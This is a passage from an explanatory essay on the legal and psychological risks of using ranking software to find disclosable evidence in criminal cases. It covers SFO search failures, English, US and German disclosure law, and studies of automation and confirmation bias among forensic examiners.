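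The problem came to light in the prosecution of three former employees of the security company G4S, whom the SFO had charged in 2020 with giving the Ministry of Justice false information about the cost of electronic monitoring. HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate, which also inspects the SFO, found in *An inspection of the handling and management of disclosure* (2024) that the SFO had not run any of its search terms with full stops or colons until the middle of 2022. In September 2022 the judge ordered the SFO to repeat searches.

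Houssemayne du Boulay, who represented one of the three, says the SFO wrote to him that summer about a key document supporting his client's defence. It had missed the document "because of the punctuation". The SFO abandoned the prosecution in March 2023. HMCPSI found that late disclosure was the main reason the case never reached trial, but also blamed poor planning, staff changes and weak record-keeping.

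According to HMCPSI, the software had worked as designed. The SFO's own guidance explained the punctuation rule, but some of the people who needed to know the rule did not, and those who did know it failed to see its consequences. Any review platform can miss words in scanned papers because character-recognition software has misread them. HMCPSI also described a common misconception, which often comes from using Word and Outlook, that searches are completely accurate.

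The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) then looked back at older cases. In *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*, published in February 2025, Wagstaff accepted that the punctuation rule could have caused the SFO to miss disclosable material. In reply to a freedom of information request, the SFO said it had repeated searches in four cases, all of which had led to prison sentences. The new searches returned 23,648 additional items. The SFO found nothing among them that might cast doubt on a conviction and had disclosed no additional documents to the defence.

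Luxton's *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* (2026) reported that 66 past convictions needed checking. According to HSF Kramer's *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 Annual Report* (2026), the SFO finished the checks in March 2026 and said it had found no material casting doubt on any of the convictions.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. After a conviction, the SFO looks only for material that might make the conviction unsafe, which is a harder test to meet than the disclosure test before trial. A document could fail that test and still have supported a useful line of cross-examination. The SFO also made these decisions itself, and Houssemayne du Boulay says it is unclear in how many of the 66 cases the SFO repeated the searches. MLex, a regulatory news service, mentions reports that evidence the SFO disclosed to one convicted person during the review could be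 used in an appeal.

In November 2025 the SFO discovered a different fault in Autonomy. The system had failed to unpack some container files, such as zipped folders and email archives, so reviewers may never have been able to see their contents. Luxton estimated that this affected about 20 cases, and the SFO was still reviewing them in July 2026. In the prosecution of three men connected with the company London Mining, the unopened containers held around 600,000 files, according to Houssemayne du Boulay, who represented one of the defendants. The SFO could not be ready for trial and eventually dropped the case. Neither a ranking nor an elusion test could have found those files, because they were never in the collection.

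The SFO has since replaced Autonomy with OpenText Axcelerate, which HMCPSI says treats punctuation differently. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, Fisher found that searches in the new system, as the SFO first configured it, did not always return all the expected results. Wagstaff described what may be the same fault, an "encoding issue" that changed how some words appeared in documents, and said that the SFO had corrected it and told the defendants concerned. Houssemayne du Boulay argues that the real problem was staff failing to pass on the punctuation rule and to reprocess the failed containers, not the software. He has an interest in the matter, but HMCPSI's account of the G4S case supports him on the punctuation rule. In March 2026 HMCPSI announced in its *SFO Disclosure follow up inspection scope* (2026) that inspectors would examine how the SFO checks its disclosure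 both before and after charge.

### The SFO's trial of ranking

The SFO has also tried TAR on disclosure in a live case, with the judge and the defence involved. Its director at the time told the Law Gazette that the software did the job "40% quicker" than a person could, "with no loss of accuracy". Clifford Chance's *Calm before a storm* (2025) reports that the SFO then expanded its use of TAR, and Mayer Brown (2026) expects the SFO to make the method mainstream. But a WilmerHale lawyer told the Law Gazette in 2026 that the SFO was only now making "tentative use" of TAR.

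The director's claim is hard to assess because, as HSF Kramer notes, the SFO's latest annual report gives few details about its use of TAR. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure when relevant documents are rare. In the collection of a million documents, software that marked everything as irrelevant would be 99% accurate. It would be more useful to know what share of the disclosable documents officers found with the ranking and what share they found without it.

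If the officers saved the time by stopping partway through the ranked list, the safety of the method depends on what they left unread.

### What do people miss without ranking?

People missed exculpatory evidence long before software ranked it. McAward's *Understanding Brady Violations* examines 386 *Brady* violations that US courts ruled on between 2004 and 2022. Hartline and colleagues cite her finding that 42% (about 160) were unintentional. Almost half of the violations occurred in homicide cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Two New Law Review Articles Highlight Cause and Effect of Brady Violations*. McAward argues that preventing honest mistakes may achieve more than focusing on punishing bad faith. Gershowitz (2025) makes a similar argument in *Accidental Brady Violations*, drawing on nearly two dozen recent examples.

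These studies cover only violations that someone discovered and proved in court. They cannot show how many cases went right, so they do not provide a human error rate to compare with the software's. A message that nobody read is also less likely to be discovered than one that a prosecutor read and hid, so accidental failures may make up more than 42% of all violations.

One serious failure in the G4S case had nothing to do with search software. The SFO had to list the relevant material on its own internal case drive, including emails between staff and witnesses. It had planned to sort the emails into five categories, describe each category and list disclosable items separately. Instead, it produced a schedule with two entries, the entire drive and a shared inbox, and marked both as not disclosable. It later disclosed a considerable amount of material from them. HMCPSI found the schedule inadequate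 and thought the team had probably run out of time. Staff tried more than once to do the job properly, but other disclosure work kept taking priority and they never finished.

People can also make the mistake seen in the simulations. An officer who reads only the suspect's chats with his buyers will miss the cousin's messages, whether or not software suggested those chats. Hartline and colleagues credit the legal scholar Andrew Chin with the point that the clustering of incriminating evidence affects prosecutors' work well beyond TAR.

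Ranking may still make officers more likely to miss evidence that helps the accused. An officer who reads a phone in date order goes through a lot of irrelevant material and may notice something unexpected, while an effective ranking leaves most of that material out. But an officer with three days to read 60,000 messages will not finish them in date order either. A second ranked search, for evidence that helps the defence, might be a better use of some of that time.

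Agencies could test this on closed cases. The SFO disclosed thousands of documents to the G4S defendants before it dropped the prosecution. The SFO could rank the same collection using only incriminating documents as examples and count how many of the disclosed documents fall below a realistic cut-off. It could then run a second search for disclosable material, starting from a handful of those documents, and see how many of the others that search finds.

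## Does the law require a person to look at every item?

In England and Wales, nobody has to read every item. Investigators and prosecutors must make a reasonable search for material that matters. On the invented phone, officers could meet this duty by running sensible searches over the 60,000 messages and reading the results, whereas a duty to read every item would require them to open all 60,000. Official guidance for federal prosecutors in the United States comes closer to a duty to read, though it is unsettled whether the Constitution requires them even to search everything they hold. German prosecutors must look for exonerating evidence but have considerable choice in how they do it.

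### How English law stopped expecting officers to read everything

English guidance used to be stricter. In 2005, the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, issued guidelines that required a disclosure officer or deputy to inspect all the relevant material investigators had kept, generally in detail, and sign a declaration that they had done so. Officers could search digital material with software, or read just a sample of it, only in exceptional cases, and they had to justify doing so on the schedule.

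In *R v Pearson and Cadman* (2006), police seized computers from a business but did not read every record on them. An expert said that doing so would take a lifetime or more. The Court of Appeal held that the police could properly search such a large volume by sample or keyword. Lord Justice Hughes added that sampling makes it more important for the prosecution to explain exactly how it sampled the material and what it has not disclosed as a result.

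The leading decision is the Court of Appeal's *R v R & Others* (2015), which held that prosecutors can comply with section 3 of the Act without reading all the material when nobody could expect them to. Investigators had seized computers holding about seven terabytes of data, and after five years in the Crown Court the case had not got past the first stage of disclosure. The trial judge stopped the prosecution as an abuse of process, and the prosecution appealed. The appeal judges said that the law prescribes the result but not the method. Prosecutors do not have to do the impossible, so they may use search terms and appropriate sampling, and they need not list millions of emails one by one. Having to search again later, perhaps because the defence has raised a new point, does not make the first search inadequate.

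This answer is slightly awkward because section 3 requires prosecutors to disclose whatever meets the disclosure test, and a search that leaves most of the material unread cannot guarantee that they will. The Court of Appeal dealt with this by holding that prosecutors need only comply substantially at the first stage, since a search for perfection would probably be illusory. A defence statement can later prompt a new search, which can fill some of the gaps. But a defendant who does not know what is on the seized devices, perhaps because they belong to somebody else, may have nothing specific to ask for.

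The judges also attached conditions. Prosecutors must form a strategy, discuss it with the court and the defence, and explain what they are and are not doing. Ideally they do this in a Disclosure Management Document (DMD), a written account of how they are handling disclosure. A lawyer for the Attorney General argued that at this early stage a judge could do little more than encourage and advise. The court rejected this argument, holding that a judge who sees a manifestly flawed approach can and should order the prosecution to change it.

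### What the guidelines allow software to do

The Attorney General's *AG Guidelines 2022 Revision Publication* (2022) applied these principles to newer tools. Prosecutors have no duty to comb through every word or byte for anything that might conceivably help the defence. The guidelines require them to disclose material that meets the test and "which they become aware of, or to which their attention is drawn". That qualification, which does not appear in section 3, could matter a great deal here. If software ranks the cousin's messages too low for anyone to read, no prosecutor becomes aware of them. Taken literally, the guidelines would mean that the worse the search, the less the prosecution had to disclose. A court would probably not accept that, because the case law requires an appropriate search and the guidelines are not law.

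The guidelines accept "algorithms or predictive coding" for reviewing material, predictive coding being another name for TAR. They describe such tools as using "unambiguous calculations", which fits software that adds up word weights but fits a language model less well, because its answer can change with the wording of its instructions. A prosecutor who used a language model could still rely on the guidelines' broader approval of "other appropriate search tools or analytical techniques", and the decision in *R v R* does not depend on any particular technology. Using a language model to search is therefore probably already lawful, although prosecutors have little specific guidance on doing it well.

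Officers who search this way have to keep records. They should note the search strategy, the software, who ran it and when, and why they searched for particular names or dates. If a search returns thousands of hits and they decide not to examine them, they should explain why. They should also log the main judgments behind refining a search or deciding not to search further. A decision to stop reading partway down a ranked list seems to belong in the same log, though the Attorney General did not mention it specifically.

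A newer edition of the guidelines has applied since May 2024. Claughton (2024), a defence solicitor, compared the two editions in *Revised Attorney General’s Guidelines on Disclosure 2024* and found the part on digital material almost identical except for the rules on scheduling, which had become much more demanding. Disclosure officers who list material in blocks need a strategy to ensure that all relevant material has been reviewed. Prosecutors do not have to review every item in a block themselves, but they should agree the strategy with investigators and then check that the disclosure officer followed it, for example by reading a representative sample.

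Claughton also notes a new instruction to consider items together, because several may help the defence when none would do so alone. This is difficult for a tool that assesses one document at a time. One message saying "I'll leave your phone at your mum's" might mean only that the suspect forgot his phone once, but a dozen, all sent on the weekends when somebody was using the phone to sell cocaine, could begin to support a defence that the seller was someone else.

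The existing rules therefore treat relevance and disclosure somewhat differently. Officers can use a search to decide which of the 60,000 messages are relevant and leave the rest unread. Under the guidance, a disclosure officer should normally review the relevant ones. The CPS allows officers to sample even relevant material in exceptional cases where a vast amount remains, but the method must be "statistically robust" and repeatable. As the earlier calculations showed, even a sound random sample can easily miss rare exculpatory evidence. The CPS suggests that concentrating on particular periods or types of search result may be more accurate.

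For keyword searches, the CPS suggests that a disclosure officer inspect the results and review the investigators' list of keywords and their settings. An officer who did both might notice that nobody had searched for the cousin, which the results alone would not reveal.

### When officers should not read everything

Privacy is another reason why the law does not require a person to read every item. Albion Chambers' *Disclosure of digital records* describes *R v Bater-James* (2020), an appeal in which a defendant argued that the prosecution should have reviewed every message on a phone or given the defence the whole download. The Court of Appeal set out principles for digital material generally. Officers should examine it only in pursuit of a reasonable line of inquiry, in stages, and should not review wholly irrelevant material. They need an identifiable reason, not just speculation, to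 examine a complainant's phone.

The CPS manual also covers a statutory code on phones that victims and witnesses hand over voluntarily. Under this code, copying a whole phone and reviewing everything on it will rarely be necessary and proportionate. Officers should first consider less intrusive ways to get the information, and they may be able to limit themselves to one conversation or a short period.

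The choice of search therefore greatly affects what is found. A search limited to the week of an alleged offence will miss a message the complainant sent a month later that contradicts her account. The defence can propose other dates or search terms, and the prosecution should invite it to do so. But the complainant and the people who wrote to her have good reason to object to a stranger reading years of their messages. Software could widen the search without a person reading every private message, although the police would then have to copy and process more of them.

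### The planned change to the Code

The current Code predates most of these tools. According to Eddison-Cook's *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), it does not address whether technology can replace line-by-line review by a person. Fisher thought it "inconceivable" that officers could accurately review and schedule all the unused material in the largest investigations by hand. His Recommendation 7 asked the government to write the use of technology into the Code at three points. The government accepted the recommendation in July 2026.

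| Stage | Who is responsible | What guidance already allows | What the amendment would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant material | Investigator or disclosure officer | Keywords, samples and predictive coding where there is a large volume | A statement in the Code that technology can be used and that nobody has a duty to review every item manually |
| Identifying material that may meet the disclosure test | Disclosure officer | Software as an aid, with sampling of relevant material in exceptional cases | Use of technology to find such material in large volumes, without manual review of every item |
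| Deciding whether material meets the disclosure test | Prosecutor | Checking blocks by sample, without reviewing every item in them | Use of technology to help review a large volume of possibly disclosable material |

The Home Office promised wording that would not create "an expectation that every item must be manually reviewed in all cases". Because of the phrase "in all cases", a full reading could still be expected in some cases, such as one with a few dozen emails. Nobody has defined "a large volume", but the existing guidelines already note that a mobile phone can hold a large volume of material, so the change would probably affect many ordinary prosecutions as well as major frauds.

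The Home Office said technology would remain an aid and would not replace "legal duties or professional judgment", but it did not list which judgments a person must make. At a minimum, the three stages still seem to need people to decide which lines of inquiry are reasonable, whether the search was good enough and whether material meets the disclosure test. The government also promised a protocol on AI in investigations and disclosure, covering human oversight, testing and record-keeping. The protocol would build on a joint procedure that police chiefs and the CPS had already developed for AI in investigations.

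The defence could still object to how the prosecution had searched, but under Fisher's recommendation it should do so as early as possible and link the objection to its defence statement. This is reasonable when the defence knows what it is looking for, but less helpful when the complaint is that nobody can tell what the software missed.

Fisher did not want to narrow the definition of relevant material to make the work easier. HSF Kramer (2025) explains that he saw its breadth as a safeguard because it encourages inexperienced officers to keep material whose importance they may not yet understand. Software could weaken this safeguard without any change to the definition if officers give it instructions narrower than the Code.

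None of this was in force when the government published its response. The response commits the government to amending the Code but gives no start date, and Eddison-Cook wrote in August 2026 that lawyers might meet these tools in live cases well before the amendments were final. To change the Code, ministers have to publish a draft, consider comments on it and lay the revised Code before Parliament. Unless they do so, the 2020 Code continues to apply, read with the case law and the guidelines.

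### Would the amendment allow disclosure without human review?

Under the government's plan, technology would assist an investigator, a disclosure officer or a prosecutor at each stage, and that person would keep the legal duty. A policy of letting software select what to disclose, with nobody checking the selection, would be hard to reconcile with that duty. Eddison-Cook therefore overstates the plan in saying that the reforms give official approval, for the first time, to identifying material "for both relevance and disclosure without any human review".

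Courts have accepted since 2006 that officers can search a large collection without reading all of it, and the 2022 guidelines approved predictive coding for disclosure, so "for the first time" is also doubtful. Putting this in the Code would be new. The Code has a firmer legal status than the guidelines and applies directly to the police.

But Eddison-Cook's description is accurate for the items that the software does not select. Suppose it marks 900 of the 60,000 messages as possibly relevant. Officers read all 900 and send 40 to the prosecutor, who discloses 25. A person has reviewed every message that the defence receives and corrected the software's false alarms, but nobody has looked at the other 59,100. If the dozen messages about the cousin are among those, the defence will not receive them, even though nobody decided to withhold them. The planned Code would permit this as long as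 the search was proper.

The third stage is more open to question. If officers identify 30,000 documents that may meet the disclosure test, a prosecutor might read a few hundred and use software to sort the rest into groups. Disclosing an entire group unread would carry little risk for the accused, though it could expose other people's private information and give the defence too much to read. Withholding an entire group unread would be far riskier for the accused. The government's response does not distinguish between the two. A sensible Code would require a person to examine much more before withholding documents than before disclosing them, because officers have already identified them as possibly helpful to the defence.

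### Does *Brady* cover evidence that nobody has noticed?

The US Justice Department's *Justice Manual* instructs federal prosecutors that all evidence and information gathered during an investigation, including anything from searches and subpoenas, should generally be reviewed. This goes further than the English guidance, but prosecutors need not read everything personally. Agents and paralegals can take part in the review, and "computerized searches" can be used. Prosecutors may delegate the work of finding material, but not the decision about what to disclose. When there is a great deal of material, they can give the defence access to it instead. The manual recommends considering this for large volumes from third parties, because a well-intentioned review may miss something.

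Defendants cannot enforce the manual in court, and it does not apply to the state prosecutors who handle most American criminal cases. Defendants' enforceable rights come mainly from discovery rules and the constitutional rule in *Brady*. The *Brady* rule plainly applies when a prosecutor has read a message that helps the defense and forgotten it. It is less clear that the government has suppressed such a message if it has sat unread on a seized phone since the arrest.

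*Kyles v. Whitley* supports arguments on both sides of this question. Curtis Kyles was on death row for a murder in New Orleans. The prosecution had not disclosed eyewitness statements that conflicted with its case, or the inconsistent accounts of an informant who might himself have been a suspect. Louisiana argued that courts should be more lenient with the prosecution when only the police had known about evidence favourable to the defendant. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a prosecutor has a duty to learn of any favourable evidence known to others acting on the government's behalf, including the police. It expected prosecutors to set up procedures to meet that duty.

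A defendant can argue from *Kyles* that prosecutors must actively look for evidence and cannot rely on their own ignorance. The prosecution can reply that the duty covers only evidence *known* to somebody on its side. The police would probably count as knowing about the cousin's messages if an officer had read them and thought them unimportant, but nobody on the prosecution's side would know their contents if software had ranked them so low that no one opened them.

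An earlier decision, *United States v. Agurs* (1976), is more favourable to the defendant. The Supreme Court said that if a prosecutor's file contains evidence highly probative of innocence, courts should presume that the prosecutor recognised its significance, even if he overlooked it. In *Strickler v. Greene* (1999), the Court confirmed that suppression can be inadvertent. But the judges in 1976 had in mind a file that a lawyer could read through. It is easier to justify presuming that a prosecutor knows the contents of a paper file than that he knows every message on every seized phone.

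In *United States v. Brooks* (1992), the defence wanted prosecutors to check police files about an officer who had given evidence in a drugs trial. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted that *Brady* can require prosecutors to search files held by an agency closely aligned with them. The defence had explicitly requested the search, and there was a non-trivial chance of finding something useful. The more burdensome a search is, the more likely it must be to find something useful before prosecutors have to carry it out.

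This approach adapts quite well to software. If the lawyer in the cocaine case asks for messages between his client and the cousin, a search would take minutes and could easily find something. A request to read all 60,000 messages in case one of them helps would be much weaker. A prosecutor who could refuse a search in 1992 because it would take months may also find it harder to refuse now that better tools can do it in an afternoon. *Brooks* is not binding nationally, though, and it concerned identified files and a specific request, so it is little help to a defendant who does not know what to request.

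Prosecutors might prefer the rule in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). Larry Youngblood was convicted of abducting and sexually assaulting a boy. Police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, which might have yielded evidence about the attacker. The Supreme Court held that failing to preserve evidence that is only potentially useful does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. It also said that police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test. Youngblood had served his sentence by the time newer DNA methods cleared him in 2000.

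On this view, unread messages resemble untested samples because nobody knew whether they would have helped the defendant. The defendant would then have to prove bad faith, which would be almost impossible if the officer had simply trusted a ranking. But the comparison is weak while the messages still exist. The court in *Youngblood* could not know what proper testing would have shown, but anyone can read the cousin's messages and judge whether they would have made a difference. The comparison is stronger if the police wipe the phone before anybody reads them.

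The Supreme Court has not decided which approach applies to unread digital evidence. *Agurs* and *Kyles* seem the better guides, since both put the fairness of the trial above the prosecutor's state of mind. But a court might limit the rule to evidence that a reasonable search would have found, which would bring American law closer to the English position. A defendant whose own phone holds the evidence has a further problem, because several federal appeals courts have held that prosecutors do not suppress evidence that the defendant already knew about or could have obtained with reasonable diligence.

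### Handing over everything

Prosecutors can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving the defence all the material, but then the defence has to search it. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, received several hundred million pages this way. He argued that prosecutors had effectively suppressed any helpful evidence because his lawyers could not read so much.

A federal appeals court rejected Skilling's argument in 2009. The files were electronic and searchable, and the prosecutors had supplied indexes and a set of important documents. Nothing suggested that they had found helpful evidence and hidden it among the files, and they were in no better position than Skilling to find it. The court left open the possibility that prosecutors would violate *Brady* if they padded a file with useless material or buried evidence they knew about.

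Some trial judges have been stricter. In *United States v. Hsia* (1998), a judge in Washington held that prosecutors could not give a political fundraiser access to 600,000 documents and then claim that she should have found the exculpatory ones herself. In *United States v. Salyer* (2010), prosecutors in California argued that identifying the favourable evidence in a very large collection would be too burdensome for them but easy for the defence. The judge saw no merit in this argument, given that the prosecution had already had about five years to investigate.

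These decisions are easier to reconcile if the main consideration is which side can more easily find the evidence. Skilling had a large and well-funded defence team. A court-appointed lawyer with a download of 60,000 messages and no review software is much less able to find evidence in them than a prosecutor who has already ranked them. A prosecution with a working tool could reasonably share the ranking or run searches for the defence.

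England tried a version of this method and gave it up. Under guidelines from 2000, prosecutors could leave material unread if there was too much to inspect, and give the defence controlled access to it. Lawyers called this "the keys to the warehouse". The Court of Appeal noted that the 2005 guidelines did not adopt this approach, and the CPS now tells prosecutors never simply to give the defence copies of devices so that it can conduct its own disclosure exercise. Unlike American prosecutors, who can sometimes leave the search to the defence, English prosecutors therefore have to carry out some kind of search themselves.

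### Data that a warrant does not cover

American prosecutors may also hold data that the Fourth Amendment bars them from searching. Officers usually cannot sort a phone's contents on the spot, so federal procedure lets them copy the whole device and later search the copy for what the warrant covers. Everything else on the copy is over-seized data. In one steroids investigation, agents with a warrant for the drug tests of ten baseball players also seized results for hundreds of other people.

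The *Brady* rule may encourage prosecutors to search this extra data for evidence that helps the accused, such as an alibi, but they would still be searching private messages that no warrant covers. The search is intrusive even if its purpose is benign, particularly when the device belongs to someone other than the defendant.

The conflict is easiest to resolve when the messages are on the defendant's own phone. He can consent to a search for messages about his cousin, although officers may find more evidence against him. He may prefer to get a copy for his own lawyers to search. Neither solution works if the messages are on the cousin's phone, because the defendant cannot consent on his cousin's behalf and the cousin has good reason to object.

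Prosecutors could ask for a second warrant, but they would need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the phone contains the evidence they describe. Hoping that something on it might help the defence is not enough. A judge could instead appoint reviewers from outside the prosecution team to run a few agreed searches and pass on only what helps the defendant. This would greatly reduce the intrusion, but the reviewers would still be searching the cousin's messages. Courts might also hold that *Brady* does not cover data the government cannot lawfully search. Prosecutors would then not have to choose between two constitutional rules, but the government would be holding evidence of innocence that neither side could access.

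Using software may not avoid the problem. A tool that ranks every message processes the private ones too, even if no officer opens them. In *United States v. Crist* (2008), a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that calculating hash values for the files on a computer was itself a search. On that reasoning, ranking all the messages on a phone to find exculpatory ones would probably be a search too. Other judges may consider the process less intrusive if it shows a person only a few results.

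Deleting the extra data would protect privacy, but it might destroy something the defence later needs. In *United States v. Ganias*, investigators kept copies of an accountant's files that fell outside their first warrant and searched them more than two years later under a new one. A panel of the federal appeals court in New York found in 2014 that keeping the files had violated the Fourth Amendment. In 2016 the full court upheld the conviction because the agents had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether they should have kept the files. If the agents had promptly deleted the files and some of them would have helped the accountant, he would have found it very hard to challenge the deletion under *Youngblood*.

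### Germany's duty to investigate both sides

Section 160(2) of the German Code of Criminal Procedure requires prosecutors to look for evidence both for and against the suspect and to secure evidence that might otherwise be lost, but it does not tell them to read every file on a seized computer. Section 110 assigns the examination of seized papers and electronic storage media to the prosecutor's office and to investigators acting on its orders. Prosecutors have some discretion over how they examine this material, so they can use software to help with the search, but they remain responsible for directing the search.

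Child abuse investigations are an obvious use for this software, because a single suspect may have hundreds of thousands of images. In 2019 the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, in Germany, announced a project with Microsoft and academic partners to develop AI that could pick out suspected abuse images from seized data. People would still have to check the flagged images, which protects suspects against false alarms. Most of the unflagged images would probably not help the defence, since having thousands of lawful photos does not rebut a charge of possessing unlawful ones.

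Sometimes, though, the exonerating evidence is next to the image that the software flagged. A picture of a naked toddler on a beach may look suspicious alone but innocent among forty other photos from the same family holiday, and an investigator who sees only the flagged image could miss this. Other exonerating evidence is outside the pictures, such as login records showing that somebody else was using the computer, or signs that a browser saved the file automatically. An image classifier cannot find this evidence, however accurate it is, so section 160(2) requires prosecutors to look for it separately. There seems to be no leading German judgment on how much of the unflagged material they must examine.

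## Do people check a machine's ranking or defer to it?

People often disagree with software when they can see its recommendation and know something about the case themselves. Experiments with fingerprint examiners and trials with judges only partly support the common worry that people simply do what a machine tells them. The greater danger with ranked evidence is probably that people may never open the items at the bottom of the list, which gives them much less chance to disagree with a low ranking. The rules in England, the United States and Germany all leave a person responsible for the search, so they work well only if that person can tell when the software has gone wrong.

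### Wrong answers and missing ones

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier describe automation bias as a tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. Psychologists had documented it in aviation long before language models existed. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, and an error of omission by missing something because the machine did not flag it. In the cocaine case, an officer would make an error of commission by treating a message about flour for a birthday cake as drug-related because the software had labelled it that way. He would make an error of omission by overlooking the cousin because the software had not flagged any messages about him.

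In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students flew a simulated plane. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them when something needed attention. They responded to only 59% of the events the computer missed. Students who watched the instruments without the computer responded to 97% of those events.

Errors of omission matter more for ranked evidence because they are hard to catch later in a case. If an officer mistakes the flour for cocaine, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer will both read the message and one of them may object, but neither will see the cousin's messages. Checking is also much harder for the officer, who would have to open tens of thousands of messages, than it was for the students, who only had to look at a gauge.

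Some omissions involve no psychological bias. An officer may suspect the ranking is poor and still stop reading at a cut-off his manager has set. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the causes of automation bias are partly technical, social and organisational, so training the officer would solve only part of the problem.

### Reasonable trust and beliefs about guilt

Relying on a good tool is often sensible. Neuroscience News' *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners* describes a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) study of specialists who compare photographs of faces. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. An examiner would usually be right to give that algorithm's answer a lot of weight, although police have wrongly arrested people after face recognition matches.

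Somebody who follows a machine and makes a mistake has therefore relied on it too much only if they trusted it more than its accuracy justified. For ranked evidence, that depends on what they trusted it to do. In the earlier example of a million documents, reading in ranked order was clearly better than reading at random. But nobody had tested whether the ranking picked out documents useful to the defence, so concluding that the discard pile contained none would not have been justified.

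High overall accuracy can hide this problem when messages that help the defendant are rare. An officer who had checked the tool on ordinary messages would have good reason to trust it, but would be wrong to trust it on those rare messages.

Confirmation bias, by contrast, comes from what people already believe about the case. *A Biased Opinion*, a psychology paper on forensic evidence, describes how believing that someone is guilty can change how people perceive or weigh evidence. An officer who is sure that the suspect sold the drugs might read "I'll leave your phone at your mum's" as a trivial errand, even if he was reading the messages in date order with no software involved.

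The two biases can reinforce each other in continuous active learning. If the officer's labels reflect his theory of the case, the software then shows him similar messages, and he may take them as independent support for that theory.

### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

The experiment closest to evidence ranking involved fingerprints. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a mark from a crime scene with a large database and gives an examiner a list of similar prints, with the most likely match first. For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), a report funded by the US Justice Department, Dror and Wertheim moved the true match to different places on such lists. A journal published the main experiment in 2012.

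The 23 participants were qualified examiners who did not know they were in an experiment, because the lists arrived as part of their normal casework. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, half with ten candidate prints and half with twenty, and had to declare every candidate an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. Each made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

About half of the lists contained the true match. Different examiners saw the same mark with its match in different positions, so the researchers could separate the effect of position from the difficulty of the mark. Examiners missed 27.4% of the matches overall, either by excluding them or by calling them inconclusive.

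| Position of the true match | Share of matches missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second of ten or third of twenty | 28.3% |
| Eighth of ten or fifteenth of twenty | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Examiners missed the match about as often when it was listed first as when it was listed last, and the differences between positions were not statistically significant. But they spent significantly longer on the match when it came first than when it came anywhere else. This included last place, even though the time recorded there also covered the extra button presses needed to submit the list.

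Examiners were more likely to miss a match when they compared it quickly, and its position in the list also mattered more then. Dror and Wertheim fitted a model in which the log-odds of a miss were about 1.97 − 0.59*t* for a match lower in the list and 0.62 − 0.31*t* for one at the top, where *t* is the logarithm of the comparison time. At *t* = 3, the predicted miss rates are 55% for lower matches and 42% for top ones. At *t* = 5, which is about seven times as long if the logarithm is natural, both are about 28%.

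Dror and Wertheim conclude that ranking increased the number of missed matches by reducing the time some examiners spent on lower candidates. But examiners chose how long to spend on each print, so the experiment cannot show that more time would have prevented the mistakes. The researchers acknowledge this when they first report the correlation.

False identifications were rare and occurred mostly near the top of the lists. Examiners made 49, or 12 after the researchers removed lists with more than one identification, which were probably clerical slips. Some examiners picked a wrong print near the top even though the true match was further down. Dror and Wertheim argue that this rules out similarity as the explanation, since the true match was the more similar print. I expect similarity to explain some of it.

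Examiners judged each candidate separately, and the wrong prints near the top probably also resembled the mark more closely than those lower down.

In one of two follow-up experiments in the same report, examiners missed more matches when the researchers scrambled the order of the candidates. But scrambling also gave the matches lower similarity scores on screen, so either change could be responsible. The other experiment varied both order and scores. The position of the match had no overall effect on misses or on the time examiners spent, though the scores did affect the time. The evidence that people look less carefully at lower-ranked items is therefore suggestive but inconsistent.

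These examiners also had to compare every candidate on the list, whereas some laboratories let examiners stop once they find a match. The experiment therefore tests how ranking affects attention to items that people open. It could help explain why an officer reads the 900th message in a batch less carefully than the first, but it does not measure what happens to messages below a cut-off.

### Digital examiners with different case information

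Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror, the psychologist who also led the fingerprint research, kept the evidence the same but varied what examiners knew about the suspect. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that they gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same data file from a work computer. The examiners were investigating a leak of confidential information and, according to Criminal Legal News, had to work alone.

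A control group received only this scenario. Other examiners also learned that the suspect had confessed, or that he had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, which was a weaker hint of guilt. Another group received information suggesting he was innocent. The researchers counted how many of 11 selected traces, such as emails, documents and chats, each examiner had found.

No examiner found all 11 traces, although none was complex. About two thirds found between five and eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer. The group with the hint of innocence found the fewest, and the group with the weak hint of guilt found the most. Examiners who knew of the confession found about as many as the control group, so a stronger suggestion of guilt did not consistently lead to a more thorough search.

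The 53 people were split into four groups of about 13, so the differences between groups are less certain than the low overall success rate. Consistency within groups was also poor. The highest score for any group was 0.51, on a measure where researchers treat anything below 0.667 as inadequate. According to a draft NIST report, two digital examiners may find different information and both be correct, so inconsistency alone does not prove a mistake. But the examiners in this study had the same file, and those who found four traces missed at least seven others in it.

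No software ranked the evidence, so the results concern the influence of case information and the limits of unaided searching. They are a reason not to assume that a careful person would have found whatever a ranking left out. Sunde's thesis, *Constructing digital evidence*, includes later articles on how examiners can protect their objectivity and how they report their findings. She found that some of their reports were one-sided or vague about the strength of the evidence, which would make it harder for readers to notice an incomplete search.

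Sunde and Dror recommend giving examiners only the case information they need for the task. This would keep a confession away from someone recovering deleted files, but withholding too much can also lead examiners to miss evidence. The Open University's *CSI* describes forensic examiners who lacked information about a case and missed blood samples that turned out to be integral to it. An officer searching for evidence that helps the defence likewise needs to know that the suspect blames his cousin, but not that the officer in charge thinks the suspect is lying.

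### Judges who overrule risk scores

Studies of judges examine real decisions in which the judge can see a score and reject it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide at a first court appearance whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns its scores into a recommendation.

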